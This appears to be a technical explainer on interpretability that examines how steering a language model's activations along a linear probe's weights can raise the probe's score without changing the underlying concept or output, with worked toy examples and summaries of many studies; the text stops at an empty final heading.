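# When steering a language model fools the concept probe instead of changing the concept

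## Probes, steering and the problem

A language model turns the text it receives into long lists of numbers, one list for every word at every stage of the computation, and uses them to produce the next word. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether some property is present, such as positive sentiment or a plural subject. Steering means editing the numbers while the model runs to change what it writes. Many researchers combine the two by using a probe to choose the edit. For example, they change the numbers in whichever direction raises the probe's score for positive sentiment and expect the model to write more positive text. It often does, but an edit can also raise the score without changing what the model writes. Such an edit is a probe-fooling edit.

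This problem has come up before in machine learning. Small changes to an image's pixels can flip a classifier's answer even though the picture still shows the same thing. Algorithmic recourse advises people on what to change to get a different automated decision, and researchers in that field have had to distinguish changes that improve a person's situation from changes that only flip the classifier's answer. Steering alters a model's internal state, which makes the error harder to catch because nobody can look at a few thousand numbers and see that the concept hasn't changed.

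### How a transformer passes an activation along

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module gathers information from the earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Neither module overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the step as

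h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

Here h(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ, the vector the model has computed for one token by the end of that layer. It equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. After the top layer, the model turns the last token's activation into a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

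Layers only add to the activation, so a vector added partway through stays in the sum. If someone adds a vector v at layer 10, the final activation differs from that of an unedited run by v plus all the changes v caused in the outputs of later layers. Those changes may carry the desired effect to the output. They may also add up to roughly −v and cancel the edit before the end. Or v may reach the final activation intact and still change no word, because no later computation depends on it.

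### Training a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what a network's intermediate layers do. Engineers now also run probes as live safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes, but the basic method has changed little. A researcher collects labeled texts, runs each one through the model with its weights frozen, saves the activation at one layer, usually for the last token, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the activation.

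In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) studied sentiment using 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. On held-out reviews, their best linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in three models, meaning that a random positive review scored higher than a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time.

A linear probe computes

g(h) = σ(w · h + b)

It multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total, called the logit, into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training finds w and b. After rescaling the activations, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, minimise the average over the labelled examples of

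log(1 + exp(−y(w · h + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where y is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. The first term is close to zero when the logit is large and has the right sign, and grows when the sign is wrong. The second penalises long weight vectors. Labelled texts are often few compared with the dimensions of an activation, so a flat boundary can separate them almost perfectly, and without the penalty the weights could then grow for ever. It also follows that many rather different vectors w would sort the same training texts about equally well. The penalty selects one of them. Nothing in the loss concerns what the model goes on to do with h.

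A multi-layer probe can learn a nonlinear boundary. The usual version has two layers, g(h) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ h)), where W₂ turns the activation into hidden values, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, W₁ combines the rest, and softmax converts the totals into probabilities. Training proceeds as before. The extra flexibility can make a probe much more accurate. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then used probes to try to recover the board state from its activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of the tiles wrong at every layer, while two-layer probes brought the error down to 1.7%.

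Such accuracy is good evidence that the information is in the activation, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues give two reasons for this distinction. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. Or the probe may rely on something that is only correlated with the concept, as word frequency is with part of speech.

### Two ways to steer

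The simpler method adds a fixed vector:

h′ = h + a v

Here v is a direction and a is the strength of the push. The next layer receives h′ in place of h and the run continues. For v, researchers commonly take the mean difference (the average activation with the concept minus the average without it) or the probe's own weight vector, scaled to length one. The probe's vector has a convenience that turns out to be treacherous: one can calculate in advance how hard to push. Adding a units of w/‖w‖ raises the logit by exactly a‖w‖. To bring the probe to a target probability p, Gao and colleagues therefore set

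a = (logit(p) − current logit) / ‖w‖, with logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p))

and add nothing if the activation already meets the target.

The other method works for any probe that has a gradient:

h′ = h − a ∇L(g(h))

L is a loss that is small when the probe's output matches the answer the researcher wants. Here the loss is lowered by changing the activation while the probe's weights stay fixed, the reverse of how a probe is trained. Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT this way. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) later introduced K-Steering, which steers towards several attributes at once.

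With a linear probe, the two formulas produce much the same edit. If L = −log g(h), the gradient with respect to h is −(1 − g(h))w, so each step adds a(1 − g(h))w. The direction is always w, and the steps shrink as g(h) approaches 1. With a multi-layer probe, the gradient's direction depends on h, so the direction of the edit varies between activations.

Researchers must measure separately whether the model's behaviour changed. One option is to use token probabilities, as Sadeghi and Becker do when they compute how far steering shifts the log-odds of positive against negative words. The other is to have a second language model judge the text that the steered model writes. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to score each text from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency.

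### An illustration: the review that stays negative

The following example and its numbers are invented. A researcher wants a model to write positive restaurant reviews and has a linear sentiment probe for layer 14. The probe is accurate on held-out reviews, and its weight vector w has length 2. The prompt asks for a review of a dinner where the soup came cold and the waiter forgot the drinks. At the last token of the prompt, the probe outputs 5%, a logit of −2.94. The researcher wants 99%, a logit of 4.60, so the formula gives a strength of (4.60 + 2.94)/2 = 3.77. The researcher adds 3.77 units of w/‖w‖ to the activation, and the probe outputs 99% on the edited activation. The model still writes a negative review, which mentions the cold soup and the forgotten drinks and says the reviewer would not go back.

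The arithmetic is correct. The 99% followed from the formula alone, and would have been the same if someone had deleted every layer above the fourteenth. A score of 99% is also a very weak condition, since it imposes only one equation on 4,096 unknowns. The activations that satisfy it form a hyperplane, and the probe gives all of them the same score. Some may well be activations the model would compute from a delighted diner's account. The edited activation is the one closest to the original activation for the bad dinner.

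Real experiments have come close to this. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate how happy or sad a story was from 0 to 10, and trained linear probes to predict the ratings from activations. They then steered with the happiness probe's weights at one layer. Probes at that layer detected a shift, but it had disappeared a few layers later, and the model's behaviour did not change. Steering at several neighbouring layers did affect the output, and steering with the mean difference worked from a single layer. The single-layer probe edit therefore failed because it was cancelled, not because the probe's weights were useless, so the layer where an edit is made can matter as much as its direction. Li and colleagues had already guarded against a similar problem in Othello-GPT by repeating their edit at every layer from a chosen starting point upwards,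 because later layers would otherwise use information about the board that the edit had not reached.

A pilot experiment on a larger model had a similar result. According to *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe predicted the preferences of Qwen-3.5-122B better than a similar probe predicted those of Gemma-3-27B (correlations of 0.946 and 0.874), yet steering with the probe changed Qwen's choices about fifteen times less than it changed Gemma's. The pilot covered only ten pairs of options, so the ratio is rough. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports trying to make a model answer more questions correctly with seven kinds of steering direction, including a probe's weights and the gradient of a probe's score. Steering changed the outputs but did not consistently improve accuracy on held-out questions. This is weaker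 evidence, because steering may be unable to produce an answer that the model lacks.

Steering sentiment is less of a problem than the invented example suggests. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the best sentiment probe steered about as well as the mean difference did. Probe-fooling is worth checking for, but we shouldn't expect it from every probe.

### What a misleading score costs

Steering requires choosing a layer, a direction and a strength. To compare the options with a judge model, a researcher has to generate and grade a batch of texts for every combination. A linear probe's score takes only one multiplication and addition per number in the activation, which makes it tempting to tune by. But when the push runs along the probe's own weights, the logit rises without limit as the strength a increases, so a search for the highest score will always favour a stronger push. Jin and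 colleagues point out that stronger pushes with existing methods steadily worsen fluency and instruction following. Probe scores also bias comparisons between methods, because they favour an edit computed from the probe over the mean difference, regardless of what either does to the text. The restaurant edit, for example, would score 99% on every test prompt without producing the intended change in the text.

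Researchers also steer to find out what a model represents, and an edit that only fools the probe can give them a false belief about the model. In the Othello work, Li and colleagues edit the activations until the probe's output is a board with one tile flipped, then look at which moves the model predicts. If the predictions fit the flipped board, they conclude that the representation of the board has a causal effect. The evidence for that conclusion is the predicted moves. The probe's new output alone would show nothing beyond the probe's original accuracy, because the edit is designed to produce that output and could do so even if the probe had picked up a pattern that no later layer uses.

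The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Bigelow and colleagues' single-layer edit left Llama's story ratings unchanged, but their other edits changed them. Had they stopped after the single-layer edit, the result would have suggested that the happiness information in Llama's activations plays no part in how the model rates a story.

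## A higher score, a changed concept and changed behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues' single-layer edit raised the happiness probe's score but left Llama's story ratings unchanged. An edit can change any of three things without changing the others: the score of the probe that supplied the edit, the concept in the model's internal state, and the output, meaning the text or the token probabilities. Changing the concept means changing the model's state so that later layers compute as they would for a text that really carried the concept. This change is the hardest of the three to measure.

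*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports a direct test of whether an edit changes the model's state. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a puzzle where the model reads a list of moves and writes down the position after each one. One bit of the position depends on the order of the moves. The researchers edited the activation at the token for the current position so that it encoded the opposite bit, and left the written token unchanged. If the edit had changed the state, the model should apply the next move to the edited bit. It did so 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random directions. When the researchers kept the edit and swapped the next move, the answer changed to fit the new move, so the edit could not have been just a fixed push towards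 one answer.

A probe-fooling edit raises the score of the probe that supplied it while later layers go on computing, and the model goes on behaving, as though the concept were absent. The possible combinations are these, where "changed" means changed in the way the concept would have changed it:

| Probe's score | State used by later layers | Output | What happened | Probe-fooling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
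| Raised | Changed | Changed | The concept changed and the steering worked | No |
| Raised | Unchanged | Unchanged | Only the probe responded | Yes |
| Raised | Changed | Unchanged | The change was too small, the task does not depend on the concept, or later layers undid the change | No |
| Raised | Unchanged | Changed | The edit steered the output by another route | No, but the score is wrong about the state |
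| Not raised | Changed | Either | The probe missed a real change | No |
| Not raised | Unchanged | Either | The edit did nothing, or acted through something other than the concept | No |

A flat probe score does not prove that steering failed. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in vision models that count objects, replacing certain middle-layer activations changed the model's count even though probes could recover little about the count from them. It also reports the opposite mismatch in the final layer, where probes recovered the count well from activations that no longer affected the answer.

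### Why accuracy does not carry over to edited activations

The argument for trusting the score is that the probe was accurate and the edit raises its score, so the concept changed. This argument needs four premises to be valid.

1. On activations from ordinary text, the probe's output nearly always matches the concept.
2. After the edit, the probe's output is "present".
3. The probe is as reliable on edited activations as on ordinary ones.
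4. The probe relies on the same information that later layers use.

Held-out accuracy supports premise 1, and the steering formula guarantees premise 2. Neither supports the other two.

Premise 3 fails because of how the researcher arrives at the edited activation. Suppose a sentiment probe labels 97% of positive reviews and 3% of negative ones as positive. On a new review, a positive label is good evidence that the review is positive, since positive reviews are about 32 times as likely to get one. Now suppose a researcher edits the activation until the probe's score reaches 99%. The score will reach 99% whether or not the concept changes, so the positive label carries no information about whether it did.

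Gao and colleagues steered until their probes gave a probability of about 0.9999, and they hit this target almost every time on every dataset. They then had a judge model grade the generated text, because hitting the probe's target does not guarantee good output. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of language models answering medical questions, found no correlation across individual cases between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering (r = −0.002).

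Premise 4 is doubtful because a model might not use everything a probe can read, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also stresses. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) confined probes to directions with a large effect on later layers. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved substantially. An ordinary probe's weights therefore include directions that help it classify but have little effect on the model.

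*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of decodability that separate these claims. The paper studies π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. A property is weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it on new data resembling the training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still predicts it after someone changes the inputs the property depends on. The paper's example is a probe for the height of whatever object the instruction names. If every training instruction named a red mug, the probe may have learned the mug's height instead, which an instruction to pick up a blue bowl would reveal.

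To test whether a property is steerable, the researcher pushes the activation along the probe's weights, as Gao and colleagues do, until the probe's output matches the value the property would have in a changed scene. The property is steerable if the model then acts as it would on seeing that scene. This test requires more than a change in the output, and it concretely defines "the behaviour that the concept would bring".

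The property Bhardwaj and colleagues tested was progress through a task. A probe at layer 0 tracked it closely (R² = 0.95) but hardly reacted when the researchers swapped the object named in the instruction. They then injected a shift of 0.2 at layer 0. Probes at all later layers gave the same readings as before, and the robot's actions still did not match those from the later point in the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that progress is strongly decodable but not steerable. However, their evidence for strong decodability came from a different probe, at layer 10, which they had retrained on swapped instructions. The injection used the layer-0 probe, which had failed the swap test. The injection seems to have fooled that probe, but the experiment leaves open whether an edit at another layer could steer progress.

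### A number stored twice

Even a perfect probe can rely on information that later layers never use. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that stores two identical copies of a sentence's structure. To apply the same idea to grammatical number, suppose two entries of an activation, n₁ and n₂, are both +1 for a plural subject and both −1 for a singular one. Later layers choose the verb from n₁ alone, so the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals 3n₁. A probe with learned weights (0, 4) has the logit 4n₂ and classifies every sentence correctly.

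The sentence begins "The key near the doors", and its activation is (−1, −1). The probe gives a 2% probability of a plural subject, and the model scores "is" above "are". To raise the probability to 98%, the steering formula adds 2 to n₂ and nothing to n₁, which changes the activation to (−1, +1). The probe now gives 98%, but the model still scores "is" above "are" by exactly the same margin.

More test sentences would not have revealed the problem, because n₁ and n₂ are equal in all of them. Probes with weights (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) give identical outputs on every sentence, but steering with (4, 0) or (2, 2) flips the verb, while steering with (0, 4) does not. If the two copies match perfectly, a penalty on long weight vectors would favour (2, 2), which flips the verb. But if n₁ is the noisier copy, training shifts weight onto n₂.

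Tucker and colleagues found signs of such duplication in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. They estimated how much each half of its 768-number activation reveals about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. The first half held 2.2 nats (a unit of information, like the bit), the second half 2.6, and the whole only 2.7, so most of the information in one half is also in the other. Edits computed from ordinary depth probes had little or no effect on BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. Edits computed from probes trained with random parts of their input masked had much larger effects. The researchers worried that a failed edit could lead people to conclude, wrongly, that the model doesn't use grammar for the task.

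A real but looser parallel involves grammatical number itself. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) found that BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. Erasing the noun encoding from the subject's activation harmed verb agreement, but erasing the verb encoding there did not. A probe trained on both kinds of word recovered number almost perfectly, yet erasing the probe's directions from the activation at the missing verb's position had little effect. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding functional if the model uses it and spurious if only the probe does.

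### The right output by another route

The output can also change as hoped while the state stays the same. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. They call h₁ disconnected because the output does not depend on it, and h₂ dormant because it is zero for every input but would affect the output if it took another value.

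Their intervention amounts to steering with a probe that computes h₁ + h₂, which reads x correctly on every input. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher wants the network to behave as if it were 5. Moving along the probe's weights until its output is 5 adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. This changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the network outputs 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading a variable and steering with it together make a stricter test than either alone. This network passes both parts of the test even though h₃ is still 1. If another layer squared h₃, it would return 1 after steering, but 25 for an actual input of 5.

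*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling this an illusion. Makelov and colleagues test for an illusion by removing the part of a direction that cannot affect the output and checking whether most of the effect disappears. Wu and colleagues applied the test to h₃ itself and found that the effect shrank there too, with the output moving from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. They regard such routes as facts about how the network works. Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that rotating the toy network's hidden values swaps the two routes, but they argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix separate components. There may be no fact about which route is the real one in a network with a single output, but there is one once other computations depend on the concept, because the routes then give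 different results.

The evidence from trained models is mixed. Makelov and colleagues found that editing one direction in a GPT-2 feed-forward layer cut the model's preference for the correct name in a sentence by 47%, although replacing the layer's whole activation did not reduce it. Wu and colleagues reply that the edit changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines hidden pathways as routes that are inactive on natural activations but affect behaviour under an edit. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in language models. On a pronoun task, most of the successes of a method that searches for effective directions came through these pathways.

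An edit that works this way isn't probe-fooling, because it delivers the behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call it a control handle in *Position*, a paper on the causal evidence that interpretability claims require. A probe's accuracy establishes a correlation, and successful steering establishes that adding a v shifts the output as a varies. Neither shows that the model represents politeness, for instance, as a variable in its computation. The vector may mix politeness with other concepts or work through a shortcut that the model does not normally take. Joshi and colleagues would want to see the effect carry over to other kinds of text and combine properly with the model's other computations. They annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supports.

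Someone who only wants polite text may accept a control handle, which changes the output without necessarily changing the concept, at the risk that it stops working on new prompts. Shih and colleagues may have found such a handle in their puzzle. They steered with a function vector, which averages the outputs of selected attention heads over examples of a task. It produced the intended next position in 64% of held-out cases, compared with 80% for editing the bit directly. But at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay within the 16 dimensions that the direct edit used. They acknowledge that later layers might convert the vector into the same bit.

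### Four results that resemble a fooled probe

A weak edit moves the state in the right direction but not far enough to change a word of the output. Token probabilities still shift slightly towards the concept, and they shift further as the strength increases. With a probe-fooling edit, the probe's score approaches its ceiling while the token probabilities barely change. Sometimes testing several strengths is not enough to distinguish the two. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering along a probe's direction at six strengths corrected none of seven models' false answers. The paper leaves open whether the direction had no causal role or the edit, made at one layer and one position, was poorly configured.

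The size of natural differences between activations is a poor guide to how strong steering must be. Shih and colleagues tested function vectors for putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and for translating into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical natural difference. When shortened to that typical length, they had less than 2% of the effect of replacing the last token's activation at every remaining layer.

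Too strong an edit makes the text incoherent. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports little effect at low strengths and incoherent output at high ones. Incoherent text doesn't show whether the concept changed. The researcher can lower the strength until the text is coherent again and look for the concept there, then steer equally far in random and unrelated directions to see whether the effect is specific. In Shih and colleagues' Llama experiment, only the right vector clearly helped. In Qwen, a vector for a different task did slightly better than the right one, with 67% of the reference effect against 54%.

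An edit can also change a concept that the task does not require. English past-tense verbs like "fell" have one form for singular and plural subjects, so even a perfect edit of the subject's number would not change the verb in "The key fell". A prompt where the next word should be "is" or "are" would show whether the edit worked. Whether an edit changes the output also depends on the layer. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), probes could detect a conversation partner's level of expertise from early layers, but that information affected the output only past the middle of the network.

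To test whether the edit failed to change the concept or the model doesn't use the concept, the researcher can replace the activation with one from a text that has the concept. If the replacement changes the output and the probe's edit does not, the edit failed to change the concept. If neither changes the output, the model may not be using the concept at that point, or the information may be spread over several layers or tokens. Shih and colleagues got less than 2% of the reference effect when they replaced one token's activation at one layer, but replacing it at all remaining layers produced the right answer every time.

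Finally, later layers may undo a real change, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one attention layer, another compensates. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but imperfect compensation for individual attention heads. These experiments removed parts of the computation, so they do not measure how often models undo steering. If a model has undone a change, the layers just after the edit will respond as they would to the concept, and the response will fade in later layers. Repeating the edit at later layers, or holding the compensating component at its value from the unedited run, should then produce the behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues' happiness edit fits this pattern because steering several neighbouring layers did change the ratings.

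A model can also undo steering in its text. McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards body positions. The model began writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation of probability. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses, while none of 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. A judge who grades only the final attempt would miss that the steering worked at first.

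## Why the direction that reads a concept may not change it

A probe can give the wrong direction for steering even when the activation stores the concept only once. Training picks the weights that best separate texts with the concept from texts without it, but activations usually move in a different direction when the concept changes. For a linear probe, we can calculate both directions, and the angle between them shows how much of an edit along the probe's weights does nothing to change the concept.

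### The best linear reader

Let μ₁ be the average activation on texts with the concept, μ₀ the average on texts without it, and Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀ the mean difference. Activations also vary among texts with the same label, because two equally positive reviews can differ in topic, length and style. The within-class covariance matrix Σ describes this variation. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and each off-diagonal entry measures how strongly two coordinates vary together.

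A probe with weights w gives an activation the score w · h. The average score differs between the classes by w · Δμ, and within a class the score has variance wᵀΣw. The best linear reader has the largest gap relative to its spread, so it maximises

(w · Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

At the maximum the derivative with respect to w is zero, which works out to

Σw = c Δμ, where c = (wᵀΣw) / (w · Δμ)

Here c is a single number, and rescaling w leaves the ratio unchanged, so we can ignore it. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of Σ gives

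w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

Statisticians call this direction the Fisher discriminant. If both classes have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance, projecting onto it gives the highest possible AUROC, and logistic regression converges to the same direction given enough data. With few labelled texts, trained probes only approximate it.

The factor Σ⁻¹ turns the probe away from the mean difference. It shrinks the components of Δμ in directions where activations vary a lot within a class and enlarges those in directions where they vary little. It can also put a large weight on a coordinate whose average is the same in both classes, if that coordinate helps cancel noise in another.

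### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they train classifiers on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a recording with two channels. The first picks up the brain signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. The best weights are (1, −1), because subtracting the second channel from the first leaves only the signal. The second channel therefore gets a weight as large as the first channel's, although it contains none of the signal. A surgeon who used the weights to locate brain function could operate in the wrong place.

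Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the trace the signal leaves in the channels a pattern. In this recording the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). Someone who wanted to make the brain signal look stronger in the recording would have to add to the first channel only. Adding a multiple of the filter would also put an upside-down copy of the signal into the second channel, where the signal never occurs.

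A probe's weights are a filter. To find the matching pattern, Haufe and colleagues multiply the filter by the covariance of the data, Σₕ, which includes the variation between classes as well as within them. Sadeghi and Becker carry this out for the best linear reader. If a share π of the texts has the concept,

Σₕ Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1 + π(1 − π) ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) Δμ

The bracket is a number, so the pattern is the mean difference Δμ, up to scale. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, restate the distinction between filter and pattern for neural networks and note that the two coincide when activations vary equally in all directions. They also coincide when Δμ lies along a principal axis of the variation, but a concept's Δμ need not lie along one.

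Filters are also less stable than patterns because they depend on the noise in the data. In simulations with 64 channels, Haufe and colleagues found that the weights of an unpenalised classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern, compared with at least 0.96 for patterns computed from the same kinds of classifier. Language models show a similar difference. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports training each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions. The two least similar weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The same measure was 0.99 for the mean difference. Two researchers who steer with their probes' weights may therefore push in noticeably different directions, even if they study the same concept in the same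 model.

### Three edits with the same score

An invented example with two coordinates shows how much this can matter. The mean difference is (1, 0), so the concept changes only the first coordinate. The within-class covariance is

Σ = [[1, 0.19], [0.19, 0.04]]

The two coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.2 and a correlation of 0.95. The model's output equals the first coordinate.

The formula gives w ∝ (0.04, −0.19), or about (0.206, −0.979) at length one. Almost all the weight goes to the second coordinate, which the concept does not change. This helps with reading the concept because the second coordinate predicts most of the noise in the first. Subtracting 4.75 times the second from the first removes about 90% of the noise variance and leaves the concept intact. If the classes are Gaussian, the AUROC rises from 0.76 for the first coordinate alone to 0.99.

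For steering, the same weights are nearly useless. The average scores of the two classes differ by 0.206. These three edits each raise the score by exactly that amount:

| Edit | Length | Rise in score | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the mean difference | 1 | 0.206 | 1 |
| Along the probe direction | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.042 |
| Second coordinate only, downwards | 0.21 | 0.206 | 0 |

The edit along the probe direction is the shortest that raises the score this far, but it produces about 4% of the output change that the concept itself would produce. In general, if the output depends only on movement along the mean difference, the shortest edit produces a share cos²θ of the full effect, where θ is the angle between the probe and the mean difference. The edit is only cos θ times as long as the mean difference, and its component along the mean difference is smaller by another factor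 of cos θ. Pushing harder can make up for the edit's length but doesn't correct its direction. To change the output by 1, the researcher would have to push 4.85 units along the probe direction, far outside the range of natural activations.

Fel and colleagues point out that removing a concept has the same problem. In this example, deleting the probe direction from the activations leaves 98% of the distance between the class averages, and a newly trained probe would still reach an AUROC of 0.75. Deleting the mean difference direction instead removes all the information a linear probe could use to detect the concept.

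The example depends heavily on the assumption that the output follows the first coordinate alone. Later layers also receive the noise, and might have learned to subtract it as the probe does. Suppose the output were the first coordinate minus 4.75 times the second. Then all three edits would change it by exactly 1, and the shortest edit would be the best. We can't tell from Σ or Δμ which kind of output a model has.

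The mean difference works in both versions because of how it changes linear outputs. If an output is a weighted sum of the coordinates, r · h, adding Δμ changes it by r · μ₁ − r · μ₀, which is exactly how much that output differs on average between texts with the concept and texts without it. An edit along the probe direction matches this difference only if later layers weight the activation much as the probe does. In a real model, later layers are not linear, so even for the mean difference this match is only approximate. The mean difference also includes everything else that differs on average between the two sets of texts. If the positive reviews are mostly about restaurants and the negative ones about car repairs, adding Δμ will push the model towards food as well as praise.

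### Between the probe and the mean difference

Whether real models behave more like the first version or the second is a question for experiments. Earlier studies mostly compared the two directions head to head. Sadeghi and Becker test a whole range between them:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the best linear reader. As λ grows, the correction for noise fades and w_λ approaches the mean difference. They express λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the two-coordinate example, λ = τ would already turn the probe from (0.206, −0.979) to (0.947, −0.321).

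Any direction can look powerful if the steering is strong enough, so the researchers compare directions at a fixed side effect. They steer the model on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia and measure how far its next-word probabilities move, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They then set the strength of each direction to produce the same small divergence. They test two concepts, sentiment and truthfulness, on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They measure truthfulness by how much higher a probability the model assigns to a true answer than to the best false one.

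In all six pairings of model and concept, reading worked best near λ = τ, and steering worked best at 10τ or more. The best truthfulness probes had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the mean difference. The mean difference was a mediocre probe, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.89, well below the best probes. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers per model, for a total of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Steering worked better with directions closer to the mean difference in 59 of them. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where adding the mean difference slightly favoured the false answers. This consistency is impressive, although the 60 combinations are not independent tests, since they come from three models and two datasets.

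How well the best sentiment probes steered depended on the texts used to compute their directions. These probes seemed to be a counterexample because they steered about as well as the mean difference, but they had learned from the first 120 words of each review, whereas the steering prompts contained 24 words and a closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts, the effect of the direction at λ = τ fell from 76–100% of the mean difference's effect to 22–54%. The change also shortened the texts, so it does not isolate a single cause.

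They also tested the idea behind the two-coordinate example directly. If only movement along Δμ affects behaviour, the steering effect of each direction can be predicted from its cosine with Δμ and the strength that the side-effect limit allows. Across the 14 directions they tried, the predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 or higher in every case. Near λ = τ, the cosines were between 0.25 and 0.46. By the cos² rule, the shortest edit that closes the score gap would move the activation only 6 to 21% of the way along the mean difference.

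The predictions had the right shape but were sometimes too low. For truthfulness in Gemma, the direction at λ = τ had 64% of the mean difference's effect, compared with a predicted 33%. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Gemma's mean difference that is useless for both reading and steering. When they removed an instruction from the truthfulness prompts, Gemma's mean difference became so weak that the direction at λ = τ steered 30% better than the mean difference. The best direction for steering was still closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading was. So the evidence favours moving from the probe towards the mean difference, but it doesn't show that moving all the way is best.

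Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from a formula and did not test probes trained by gradient descent. They had too few texts to estimate Σ fully, so the direction at the extreme probe end of the range is not the true Fisher discriminant. They measured shifts in probabilities, which may not change the model's answer. Equal disturbance on neutral sentences may not mean equal disturbance on the task. For a third concept, whether the model lacks the answer to a question, the two directions differed little in effect. In Qwen and Gemma, steering with the probe made the model say "I don't know" about as often as steering with the mean difference did.

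Fel and colleagues found a similar preference in an image classifier, using training instead of steering. In their training photographs, the background always matched the type of bird, so a classifier could identify the bird from the background alone. They penalised the classifier for relying on a background direction, and tried directions ranging from the best linear reader, through the mean difference, to the direction of greatest overall variance. With the best linear reader, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was only 61 to 63%. Accuracy rose as the direction approached the mean difference, levelled off, and then fell as the direction approached that of greatest overall variance. Penalising the best linear reader apparently constrained coordinates that hardly varied and left the classifier free to use the others.

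### What later layers respond to

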